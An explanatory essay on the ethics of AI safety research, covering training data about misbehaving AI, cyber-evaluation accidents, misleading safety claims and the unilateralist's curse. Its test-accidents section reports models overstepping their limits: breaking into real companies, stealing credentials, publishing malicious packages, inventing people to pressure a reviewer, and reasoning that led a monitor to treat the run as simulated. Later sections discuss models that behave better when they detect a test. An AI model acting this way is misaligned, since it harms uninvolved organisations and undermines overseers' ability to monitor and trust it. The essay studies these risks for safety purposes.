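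Adding text about badly behaved AI had less effect, raising the rate by 6 points on the questions with matching documents and not at all on the others. The added text was about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to 550,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. One more paper about deceptive AI therefore probably makes very little difference, except perhaps if it describes a kind of misbehaviour that models haven't read about before.

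All four versions then received the same further training, including some on safety. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version given documents about well-behaved AI. Even the version given documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. But when they added the documents near the end of pretraining instead, some of the harm lasted.

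In these experiments, the models only chose between two written answers, which is very different from carrying out a deception, something models this small can't do. Each training run was so expensive that Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat it to measure how much the results vary by chance, so the 6-point increase is less certain than the 36-point fall. They also left out several methods that leading companies now use in later training, and those methods might weaken the effects.

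*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises related evidence from 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent a similar spread of misbehaviour. So documents may need to address the particular association that causes the problem, and general examples of good conduct may not be enough.

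None of this is a good reason for researchers to stop writing about dangerous AI. Many of the documents that worked best described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, and nobody can write those without thinking about the harm. The remedy also seems to take little extra training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens at the very end of pretraining. Adding documents about well-behaved AI did lower scores on seven tests of general ability, by 2 to 4 points on average.

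Some writing may be more dangerous for a model to read, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor its written reasoning. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers could filter such texts out of the training data. People could still read them, but the filter would protect only the models whose developers use it.

### Accidents during tests

Testers ask a model to attack a practice network to find out whether it could help criminals break into computers. They often switch off some of its safeguards to see the most it can do. The test is safe only if the model can't damage anything outside it.

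On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during an exercise called capture the flag, in which a model has to find secret information on another computer. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

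Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

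Six runs led to these break-ins, about one in 23,500. At that rate, an accident is unlikely in a few dozen tests but likely when a company runs more than a hundred thousand.

Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, but later said it had been wrong to draw such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But when researchers replayed parts of the run and made it clearer that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

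The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in late July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

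Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures give only a rough comparison of the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Mistakes in the set-up also led some agents to believe they couldn't complete the task within its intended limits, although others broke the limits when they had everything they needed.

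The people who ran the tests bore only part of the harm. Companies that knew nothing about the tests lost control of passwords and data, and strangers had to deal with deceptive messages. Both groups may benefit from safer AI in the long run, but nobody asked whether they would accept the risk. MacAskill and Mogensen's ambulance case raises the same problem, although the townspeople in that case know about the ambulance.

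Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, reports that internal tests resumed after a short pause. Outside tests of unreleased models had also resumed, under new rules. Testers should normally block internet access and check before every evaluation that the block works. They should confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what it must not do, and use a monitor that can end the run if the model breaks those limits. A drawback of the halt was that outside testers couldn't look for dangerous cyber abilities in Anthropic's unreleased models while it lasted.

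The accidents exposed a recklessness in Mythos 5 that Anthropic's checks before release had missed. When Anthropic later built a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the original incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI clearly helped the defenders by making its own accident public, because Anthropic might otherwise have taken much longer to find break-ins that dated back months.

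But researchers could have learned most of this without harming anyone. Anthropic has since deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that it could complete by cheating. In later tests the model attacked what appeared to be other companies' systems, but there were no real targets, and a second model invented the results of each action. The experiment showed that learning to cheat can lead a model to attempt a long series of harmful actions. In the July incidents, checking the internet connection before the tests began would have taken little effort and prevented the break-ins. The incidents are therefore a much stronger argument for better containment than for ending tests of dangerous abilities.

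Containment makes some results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment wasn't real. Anthropic therefore can't be sure that they would do the same to a real company. Limited internet access would make a test more realistic, but the safety of people outside the test would then depend on a monitor stopping the model in time.

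## Safety claims that mislead

A mistaken safety result does harm only if it changes what somebody does. For example, a developer might release a model, drop a safeguard or cancel a second test because of it. This can happen even if the researchers are sincere.

### How a wrong error rate leads to a release

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. It uses a test that passes 95% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is:

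(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 4.5%

The test is weak but useful, since a pass more than halves the risk. Suppose the researchers who designed it claim that it passes only 10% of dangerous models. With 0.1 in place of 0.4, the formula gives a risk of 1.2%. A developer that accepts at most a 2% risk trusts the claim and releases the model, which it would have held back if it had known the true figure.

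The mistake changes the release decision only for developers whose limit lies between 1.2% and 4.5%. A developer with a limit of 5% would release the model whichever figure it used, and one with a limit of 1% would withhold it in both cases.

A 2% limit makes sense if releasing a dangerous model does 49 units of harm and releasing a safe one does 1 unit of good. The misled developer releases every model that passes, which is worth 0.855 × 1 − 0.04 × 49 = −1.1 units on average. Without the false claim, it would have released nothing, which is worth zero.

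The same test does good when the developer is careless and would otherwise have released every model. Releasing everything would have given an average result of 0.9 − 4.9 = −4 units. Holding back the models that fail improves this to −1.1, even though the developer believes the wrong error rate. False assurance therefore does harm when the developer would have been careful without it.

### Capability gains reported as safety gains

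A claim can also mislead even when every measurement behind it is correct. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in its title to mean passing off improvements in capability as improvements in safety. For example, a company might announce that a larger model is safer because it scores higher on a truthfulness benchmark (a standard set of scored questions), when the model may simply know more.

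To find out which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with a correlation that runs from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

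The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
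|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fair decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
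| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The negative correlations matter as much, because they mean that more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. If a company reported only its TruthfulQA score, that score would tend to improve as its models became more capable, without any safety work, even while other risks grew.

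Whether a measure is open to this problem can depend on its formula. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time, so both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score is still a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model.

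A high correlation suggests that larger models will acquire the property anyway, so researchers may do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

Later work suggests that even the safety benchmarks that don't track capability don't share a common quality of "safety". *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data and finds very low correlations between many of these benchmarks, except for three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The rankings from BBQ-accuracy,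 often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

Researchers don't even consistently separate safety benchmarks from capability benchmarks. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and general capability. But it measures capability by users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site that compares models, and Ren and colleagues had examined the same votes as a benchmark of alignment.

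*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models. It would score this well because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognising harmless ones.

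Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, scored as the safest of 18 models. The AgentHarm score that Wang and colleagues used doesn't record whether a model refused, so a model that attempts a harmful task and fails can look safe. A developer who trusted that score might be surprised when a more capable version of the model succeeded.

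### Explanations that fail when researchers check them

Interpretability could offer another kind of assurance. Researchers could look inside a model for signs of deception as well as observe its behavior, but they need a method that detects those signs when they are present.

The sparse autoencoder was one promising candidate. It is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a much larger set. People can often identify what a feature represents, such as a topic or a tone of voice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to train the detector. The features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that need little compute and are trained directly on the internal numbers. Because of this result and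 related work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at finding flawed datasets and misleading patterns in data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Two of the five researchers also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent.

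Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. If a method found a sign of danger in only 9% of dangerous models, and never in safe ones, then finding nothing would reduce the developer's 10% risk to:

(0.1 × 0.91) / (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9) = 9.2%

The inspection would be almost worthless, but a report with hundreds of neatly labelled features might make it look far more convincing than it is. Real models may be easier or harder to interpret than artificial data. So far the main loss seems to have been research time, because developers don't appear to have relied on sparse autoencoders alone when deciding whether to release a model.

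### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural testing relies on the assumption that a model will act the same way once people are using it. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell testing from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple probe could identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time.

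Some models also say they suspect they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A single run can't show how typical that increase is.

Recognising a test also affects how models behave. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. The link might arise only because prompts that look like tests are also more obviously harmful. But in other experiments, altering models' internal signal for being tested changed whether they complied with harmful requests. Anthropic found similar evidence in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8% without the signal.

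Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 8% = 6.4%, which is fairly close to 8%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.4%. The developer would see a sixteenfold improvement, although the model's behaviour towards real users had not changed.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested doesn't solve the problem, because the model may recognise other tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the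 results were unreliable. This avoided false assurance, but it could protect the public only if the developer treated a missing verdict as a reason for caution.

### Visible and hidden problems

Sound safety research might also create false assurance by solving only the problems that people can see. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a release until it is solved. An example is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. An illegible problem is obscure or hard for those people to grasp, so they may allow a release without a solution. Wei Dai's list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the risk that AI systems will be poor at philosophy, which could lead to disastrous mistakes once people rely on them for advice about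 what matters.

If leaders delay a release only until the visible problems are solved, solving one of them brings the release closer and leaves less time for the hidden ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on visible problems may have low or even negative expected value, much like work on capabilities. Making a hidden problem visible would be almost as good as solving it. A project can also go from helpful to harmful partway through, because once a team has made its problem visible, further work on a solution may hasten the release. At that point the team should consider moving to another problem.

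The argument depends on what leaders would do if the visible problem remained. Suppose that solving it now allows a safe-looking release in five years. If nobody works on it now, someone will solve it in eight. The hidden problems carry a 10% risk in a release after five years and a 7% risk after eight, because researchers have longer to study them. If leaders would wait, solving the visible problem early adds 3 percentage points of risk. But if they would release in five years regardless, and the unsolved visible problem carries a 5% risk of its own, solving it removes about 5 points. With a probability h that leaders would wait, the change in risk is:

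3h − 5(1 − h) = 8h − 5

Early work on the visible problem does harm only if h is above 62.5%.

Many replies to Wei Dai question whether leaders would wait. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". A reply to *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argues that even a worried laboratory leader would face pressure from investors to speed up again, or lose out to a competitor. Anthropic did halt its cyber evaluations after the break-ins of 2026, but a company gives up much more by holding back a finished product than by pausing tests.

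Wei Dai answered that the argument could be restated to cover only problems that are likely to delay a release in practice. That makes it more accurate but much narrower. Another reader gave an example it doesn't cover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, and the reader thought a poor description of how Anthropic's model should behave was very unlikely to delay the company. On that view, if Carlsmith stayed away, the description would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

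The same reader argued that problems are often easiest to solve when they have just become visible, because researchers can then demonstrate them in experiments. Wei Dai had anticipated a related reply, drawn from Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, that work on today's visible problems may build the skills needed for harder ones. Another objection was that hidden problems may have stayed hidden because they don't matter much, in which case the advice would lead scarce researchers to work on unimportant problems.

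One critic agreed with the conclusion but distrusted the reasoning, because "people will respond badly" could be an argument against almost any improvement. The critic worried more that solving visible problems makes hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. Wei Dai replied that the case against capabilities research also depends on people responding badly, by releasing powerful systems too early.

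The argument is strongest when a problem is holding up a release, the remaining problems are serious, and extra time would help with them. It doesn't apply to research showing that a problem still exists. One reader noted that if attacks on models keep succeeding and defences keep failing, publishing this supports a more cautious policy.

### Whether ambitious projects mislead more often

Nobody seems to have measured whether ambitious safety projects produce more false assurance than incremental ones. Ambitious projects probably reach wrong conclusions more often, because their claims are broader and harder to check. Researchers can test a detector of harmful prompts on prompts they have labelled, but they don't have labels for everything that happens inside a large language model. Korznikov and colleagues had to create artificial data to have known answers to check against. People who have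 spent years on a large idea also want it to work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says of its negative results that "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

But a wrong conclusion does harm only if someone acts on it, and people are more likely to act on incremental results. Suppose an ambitious project has a 60% chance of reaching a wrong conclusion and a 5% chance that a developer relies on its result, while an incremental project has a 20% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being relied on. If the two chances are independent, the ambitious project misleads a developer 3% of the time and the incremental one 10% of the time. The ambitious project then does more expected harm only if each of its mistakes is more than about 3.3 times as damaging.

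A claim to understand a whole model could persuade a developer to drop several safeguards at once, whereas a good score on one benchmark might replace a single check. At present, though, most of the evidence of misleading claims concerns benchmarks, which are incremental work that companies already use. Wei Dai's argument also applies mainly to practical work on problems that leaders recognise. Misleading claims from ambitious projects are likely to become more dangerous as the projects appear closer to success, because developers will have more reason to rely on them.

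### Replication, error rates and limited claims

The false claim in the opening example could easily come from a small sample. Suppose the researchers tested ten dangerous models and only one passed. If 40% of dangerous models actually pass the test, the researchers had a 4.6% chance of seeing one or none pass. At the usual 95% confidence level, their data are therefore compatible with a pass rate as high as 39%. If they had reported that upper limit, the developer would have calculated a remaining risk of up to 4.4% and held the model back.

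To bring the risk below 2%, the test must pass no more than about 17% of dangerous models. Showing this with the same confidence would require testing about 80 dangerous models and having no more than eight pass. Researchers can make such models by training them to misbehave, but these may be easier to catch than models that became dangerous by accident.

Repeating a study with more models can expose a coincidence. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 would have shown a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Researchers also need to publish negative results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that few had been published about sparse autoencoders,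 which would have made the method look better than it was.

A second test of the same model helps if it fails in different ways from the first. If two independent tests each pass 95% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones, a model that passes both has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous, so the developer in the example could release it without relying on a false claim. But if every dangerous model that passes the first test also passes the second, perhaps because it recognises both as tests, the risk stays at about 4.7%, and a developer who assumes the tests are independent would estimate less than half that.

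Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a safety score also state what it measures, how they calculated it and which models they tested. Ren and colleagues want anyone who introduces a safety benchmark to report how its scores correlate with capability, and want developers to claim a safety improvement only if it exceeds what greater capability alone would bring.

A benchmark's caveats prevent misreading only if readers see them along with the score. The BBQ paper presented one part of its benchmark as a comparison for the real test of bias. Scores on that part have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer measures that exclude capability by design, such as calibration error, because a developer can't remove that protection when quoting the number.

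## The unilateralist's curse: the model and the rational correction

A team can weigh a project's possible harms honestly and still misjudge them. If several teams could carry out the project, a single team that underestimates the harms can cause them by going ahead.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne strain. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare a defence or help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think the risk is too high, but one disagrees and describes the discovery at a conference, after which nobody can keep it secret. In a real case, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few would do little harm. Their descendants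 destroyed large areas of farmland.

Both are unilateralist situations, in which any one member of a group can take or block an action that affects everyone. The unilateralist's curse is the excess of harmful actions that results when each member acts on their own estimate of the action's value.

### The model

Suppose N actors are each considering the same action. None of them knows its true value to the world, V, which is the same whoever acts. Each actor's estimate is V plus an independent random error. They all want to do what is best for the world, so each acts if their own estimate is positive.

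Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. If the action is harmful, V is negative, and an actor takes it only if their error is greater than −V. Each actor therefore refrains with probability F(−V), and all of them refrain with probability F(−V)ᴺ. The probability that somebody acts is:

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One actor then has a 15.9% chance of overestimating the action's value by enough to take it. The table gives the probability that at least one actor in a larger group does so.

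| Number of actors | Chance that somebody takes the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

Bostrom and colleagues say that the probability passes 50% with four actors, but the exact figure is just below 50%. As the group grows, the probability approaches 100%, unless errors have an upper limit and the action is so harmful that no possible error could make it look good.

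Good actions don't have the same problem. If V is +1, the group misses the benefit only if every actor underestimates V by more than 1. With five actors, this happens about once in 10,000 cases.

Fewer people misjudge a more harmful action. When V is −2, the chance that one of five actors takes it is only 11%. The expected loss is then 0.22, compared with 0.58 when V is −1, so in a group this size, moderately harmful actions cause the most expected damage. But in a group of 100, the chance that someone takes the V = −2 action is about 90%. A large field therefore can't assume that a serious harm will be obvious enough to deter everyone.

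The actors in this model are unselfish, and their estimates are unbiased because the errors average out to zero. Optimism is a separate problem, since it would make even a single actor take too many harmful actions. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that general pessimism wouldn't remove the curse. If every actor's estimate is half a unit too low on average, a group of five still takes the action with a value of −1 in 29% of cases, and a group of ten takes it in about 50%.

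The curse does most harm when nobody can reverse the action, as with a published discovery. It is milder when people can undo the damage, but it remains because doing so takes resources and they may not notice the problem in time. Actors who disagree may also keep undoing each other's work.

### Auctions, juries and organisations

The model resembles the winner's curse in auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field, the one with the highest estimate wins, and it has probably overestimated the field's value. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner paid too much.

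Bidders in an auction want something for themselves, whereas the actors in the model want to help everyone. The losses also fall on different people. A company that bids too much loses its own money and soon finds out, but when a research team publishes something dangerous, others suffer most of the harm and may never trace it to the publication.

Like the optimizer's curse, the unilateralist's curse comes from acting on the highest of several uncertain estimates. The difference is that these estimates are all of the same project and come from different people, whereas the optimizer's curse affects a single funder choosing among many projects.

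Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse side of this theorem. When V is −1, the average of five estimates is wrongly positive only 1.3% of the time, and a majority of the five is wrong 3.1% of the time. The highest of the five is wrongly positive 58% of the time. The group has the same information in each case, but if any member can act alone, whether the action is taken depends only on the highest estimate.

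The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) studied organisations that work this way, which they called polyarchies. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one member approves it. Under unanimity, every member has to approve. Suppose an organisation has two members, each of whom independently approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. As a polyarchy, it accepts 96% of good projects and 36% of bad ones. Under unanimity, it accepts 64% of good projects and 4% of bad ones.

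If good and bad projects are equally common, both organisations make the wrong decision 20% of the time, the same as one member deciding alone. A polyarchy suits an organisation that loses little when a project fails, which is the situation hits-based funders usually have in mind, but it does badly when a single bad project can do great damage.

*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) derives the preferences that such organisations appear to have from the outside. A polyarchy behaves roughly as if it gave each project the highest value that any of its members gives it, which makes the organisation more willing to take risks than its members are. Unanimity has the opposite effect. The members in this model may want different things, whereas the actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model all want the same thing and differ only in their estimates. Either kind of difference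 can lead a field to take more risks than its typical member would accept.

### When any one member can block an action

Some actions need everyone's cooperation, so any one person can prevent them. A treaty may need every signatory to ratify it, and a team may require all co-authors to agree before it publishes a paper. In these cases, the group acts only if the person with the lowest estimate of the action's value agrees, so it carries out too few good actions.

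The same mathematics applies, with the signs reversed, when any one actor can block an action. If V is +1, each of five actors has a 15.9% chance of wrongly opposing the action, so there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may reflect honest disagreement about what would help. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would obstruct peace talks.

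The next table compares four ways for a group of five to decide, using the same normal errors as before.

| Who decides | Harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead | Good action (V = +1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 16% | 16% |
| Anyone can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone can block | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |

Giving everyone a veto prevents almost all harmful actions, but also more than half of the good ones. That trade-off may be reasonable if the harm could be catastrophic and the benefit is modest. When the harm and benefit are of similar size, giving everyone a veto is as bad as allowing anyone to act.

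### Judging the action as if nobody else will take it

Actors who can't communicate can still reduce the curse by reasoning about when their own choice matters. An actor's choice makes no difference if somebody else is going to act anyway, so it matters only if nobody else does. In that case, everyone else has considered the action and decided against it, which is evidence that it is worse than it seems.

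The correction is to ask what the action would be worth in the decisive case and to act only if that value is positive. Similarly, rational bidders in an auction ask what the prize would be worth if their estimate were the highest, and they bid less as a result, which is known as bid shading.

For example, suppose that the true values of one type of action follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in estimating them do too. By Smith and Winkler's correction, a single actor should then expect an action to be worth half their estimate. Half of a positive number is still positive, so the actor should still take every action that looks good.

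Now suppose there is a second actor, who acts on any positive estimate. The first actor's choice then matters only if the second actor's estimate is negative. In that case, if the first actor's estimate is just above zero, the action has an expected value of −0.33, so the first actor should refrain. The first actor needs an estimate of at least 0.84 to outweigh the evidence from the second actor's decision not to act.

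The second actor can reason in the same way and become more cautious. Their decision not to act is then weaker evidence of harm, because they would now refrain even from actions that look slightly good, so the first actor can be slightly less cautious. When all actors use the same threshold, Bostrom and colleagues give the best one as 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

If V is −1 and there are four actors, raising the threshold to 1 lowers the probability that somebody acts from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also makes the group more likely to miss a good action. If V is +1, the probability that nobody acts rises from less than 0.1% to 6.3%.

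These thresholds rest on strong assumptions. Every actor has to know how many others there are, how the true values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent and that everyone else uses the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues point out that in practice people start with different beliefs, share some of their information and don't know how many others could act. They doubt that people can usually do the calculation, because the value of an action is rarely a single number. They therefore also suggest simpler rules for following their principle of conformity, which says that people in such situations should become less likely to act alone.

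An actor can still use the central idea without the numbers. A team that has found something dangerous can ask why no other team has published it. If probably nobody else has found it, the lack of publication is little evidence of whether publishing is safe. But if several competent teams have probably found it and kept quiet, they may have noticed a danger that this team has missed.

### Why following one's own signal is not an equilibrium

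The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* extends this reasoning. It accepts Bostrom and colleagues' mathematics, but argues that people often forget that the result concerns actors who ignore the decisive case. To find out what rational actors would do, it adapts work by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) on groups, such as juries, that must decide unanimously.

This model is simpler than the one with normally distributed errors. Publishing a discovery is either good or bad for the world, with equal probability. Each of N researchers gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right with probability p. They can't talk to each other, and the discovery becomes public if any of them publishes. They all gain equally if the group makes the right decision, and publishing a bad discovery is as serious a mistake as withholding a good one.

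Take 15 researchers whose signals are right 75% of the time, and suppose they all follow their own signals. A researcher with a favourable signal is in the decisive case only if the other 14 got unfavourable ones. The one favourable signal cancels one of these, which leaves 13 unfavourable signals. Each of them multiplies the odds that the discovery is bad by 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the odds are 3¹³ to 1, or about 1.6 million to one. In general, the probability that publishing is good in the decisive case is:

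1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᴺ⁻²)

With three researchers and the same signals, this is 25%. It is below 50% for any group of three or more, so a rational researcher would stay silent despite a favourable signal. If everyone else follows their own signal, each researcher does better by not following theirs. Everyone following their own signal is therefore not an equilibrium, since an equilibrium is a set of strategies that no actor would want to depart from alone.

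Always staying silent is an equilibrium only when the stakes require more confidence than a single signal can give. If the other researchers stayed silent whatever their signals were, a researcher could learn nothing from their silence. A researcher with a favourable signal would then have only that signal to go on. It makes publication 75% likely to be good, which is enough to justify publishing when the stakes are equal. But if publishing a bad discovery were four times as serious as withholding a good one, for example, the researcher would need to be at least 80% confident, and so would stay silent.

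### Acting with a limited probability

Between these extremes, there is an equilibrium in which researchers with unfavourable signals stay silent and those with favourable signals publish at random with probability *a*.

If publishing is good, each of the other researchers has probability p of getting a favourable signal, so each of them stays silent with probability 1 − pa. If publishing is bad, each stays silent with probability 1 − (1 − p)a. For a researcher with a favourable signal, the odds that publishing is good in the decisive case are:

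p / (1 − p) × [(1 − pa) / (1 − (1 − p)a)]ᴺ⁻¹

The first part is the evidence from the researcher's own signal, and the second is the evidence from the others' silence. Researchers are willing to leave the decision to chance only if publishing and staying silent are equally good, which with even stakes means that these odds must be exactly 1. Solving for a gives:

a = (r − 1) / (pr − (1 − p)), where r = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(N − 1))

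With 15 researchers and 75% accuracy, r is about 1.08 and a is about 0.15, so each researcher with a favourable signal should publish about 15% of the time. This probability falls as the group grows, because more people then have a chance to publish.

Bostrom and colleagues make the same point in a footnote to their 2013 version. In their example, each actor sees a green light when an action seems good, and the light is right 75% of the time. When there are several actors, they do better if each acts on a green light only some of the time rather than always. If the action is good, most of them see a green light, so at least one is still fairly likely to act.

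The next table gives the results for 15 researchers with 75% accuracy. The last column assumes that good and bad discoveries are equally common.

| How the group decides | Publishes when it is bad | Stays silent when it is good | Makes the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own signal | 99% | almost 0% | 49% |
| Rational equilibrium | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One researcher decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
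| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

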